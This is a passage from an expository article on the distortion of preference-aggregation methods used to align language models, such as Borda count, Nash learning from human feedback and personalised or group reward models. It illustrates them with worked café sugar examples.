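In 2026, Shah proved the upper figure for random choice from full rankings with help from the AI model GPT-5.6-Sol. Charikar and colleagues proved both limits for rules that pick one option from pairwise shares.

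The Borda count does much worse. With n options, its metric distortion is 2n − 1. Suppose a café offers ten cups, one with two teaspoons of sugar and nine with 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.08 teaspoons. Two teaspoons is the ideal for 89 per cent of customers, and 0.99 is the ideal for the other 11 per cent. Every customer prefers the cup with 0.08 teaspoons to the other eight nearly unsweetened cups, and 11 per cent also prefer it to the cup with two. It therefore wins 90.1 per cent of its comparisons, while the cup with two teaspoons wins 89 per cent. A pooled fit ranks the cup with 0.08 teaspoons first, although it is on average 16 times as far from customers' ideals as the cup with two.

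This example depends on people reliably tasting a difference of a hundredth of a teaspoon. If they guessed between the nearly identical cups, each of those cups would lose about half of its comparisons with the others, and two teaspoons would win easily. Goyal and Sarmasarkar prove that such errors help in general. They assume that the odds of choosing one option over another equal the inverse ratio of their distances from the person's ideal point, raised to a power θ greater than 1. If θ is 2 or less, the Borda count's distortion stays below a fixed limit regardless of the number of options. For larger θ, the distortion grows with the number of options, but more slowly than without errors.

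Distortion depends on the choice of options too. *On the Distortion of Voting with Multiple Representative Candidates* (2017) shows that the Borda count's expected distortion also stays below a fixed limit if the options are a random sample from the same population as the voters. A chatbot's answers don't meet this condition, because they are not a sample of what its users want, and several of them may be nearly the same.

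### Distortion without distances

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, apply the idea to language models but do not assume distances. They consider distances too restrictive because the triangle inequality implies that if one person likes both x and y, anyone else who likes x must also like y reasonably well. They let each user give each answer any score between 0 and 1, and assume that the user's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with those scores. Their guarantees therefore also cover people with ideal points, provided that these people's scores fit this range and their choices follow the logistic link.

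Let b measure how consistently people answer, so that someone who scores two answers 1 and 0 chooses the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^−b). Here distortion is the best achievable average score divided by the average score a method achieves. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a ratio below

(b/2) · (1 + e^−b)/(1 − e^−b),

even with infinitely many users. For b = 5, where people choose the better of those two answers 99.3 per cent of the time, this is about 2.5. The proof uses a population in which a small minority strongly prefers one answer and everyone else slightly prefers the others. The proportions are such that every pair of answers splits evenly, so the data can't reveal which answer the minority cares about.

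Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats more than half the time, rather than fitting scores. Social choice theorists call such a mixture a maximal lottery. In the three-person cycle above, it would serve each coffee a third of the time. For an ordinary pooled reward model, the worst-case distortion at b = 5 is between 2.5 and 6.4 if training can change the language model without restriction. If training has to keep the model close to its starting point, the pooled method's distortion can grow exponentially with b, or be unbounded for some ways of choosing the pairs. The guarantee for Nash learning stays the same under this restriction.

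### A reward for each person or group

A developer who can give people different answers can avoid much of this loss. In the first café, serving each customer their own ideal would reduce the average distance from 1 to 0. Personalised reward models such as PAL are designed for this, but they need several comparisons from each person and a record of who made them. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues also warn in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) that extreme personalisation could reinforce people's biases and create echo chambers.

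Adapting to groups requires less data. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train a single system whose answers depend on which groups a user belongs to. Each user supplies one comparison and may belong to several groups. With enough data, the system meets the limit of Gölz and colleagues within every group at once, whereas Nash learning guarantees it only for the population as a whole. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite, and training is allowed to change the system enough to serve that favourite, the group's distortion approaches 1.

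Brodkey and colleagues tested the method by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. In the group with the worst result, the average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. But the developer has to define the groups beforehand, and the guarantee is weaker for small groups. If group membership is unrelated to taste, the method's worst case is no better than that of treating everyone the same.

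### A small set of rewards

Halpern and colleagues propose training several reward models without recording who made each comparison. Each model has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the models that prefer one answer equals the share of people who prefer it. In the first café, two models are enough, one with an ideal at 0 and a weight of two thirds, and one with an ideal at 3 and a weight of one third.

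They prove that some set of models, with a size proportional to 1/ε, has an average squared error of at most ε, however diverse the population. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, so they use a heuristic that trains the models one at a time, fitting each new model to the errors that remain and then adjusting all the weights.

They tested the method on four datasets, three with human ratings and one with ratings from AI models. In many cases, two to four reward models matched the shares of raters better than the best possible single model that always picks the majority's choice. This baseline is easy to beat because it predicts unanimity even when only two thirds of raters agree. In the café example, its squared error is 0.11 on every pair, while the pooled Bradley–Terry model's probabilities have an average squared error of 0.003. The stronger argument for using several reward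 models is that each ranks answers consistently from one point of view, so a developer can train a separate language model on each.

Different populations can produce the same pairwise shares. If half of a group ranks three options ABC and half CBA, every pair splits evenly. Every pair also splits evenly if half rank them ACB and half BCA, but B is nobody's favourite in the first group and half the people's favourite in the second. This ambiguity disappears if the options and people's ideal points lie on a line and we know the order of the options. If the order is A, B, C, nobody can rank them ACB, and the three pairwise shares determine what fraction of people hold each of the four possible orderings. In two or more dimensions, the ambiguity can remain.

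The developer also has to decide how to use the set. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing users several answers, letting them choose a model, or picking a model at random according to the weights. In the café, random picks would often give people the wrong coffee. The average distance would be 1.33, the same as serving everyone one teaspoon and worse than serving everyone none. The average squared distance would be 4, which is worse than serving everyone either amount.

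### An explicit rule

If everyone has to receive the same answer, the developer can at least choose the aggregation rule openly. Nash learning is one such rule. Under it, customers in the first café always get a cup without sugar, because a majority prefers that to each alternative. For a third of them, this is the cup furthest from their ideal.

A developer who has estimated people's ideal points can also calculate an average directly. Minimising average distance gives no sugar here, and minimising average squared distance gives one teaspoon. This requires enough comparisons to locate the ideal points. The developer also has to decide whether one person's large loss should outweigh several people's small ones, which can't be determined from people's rankings.
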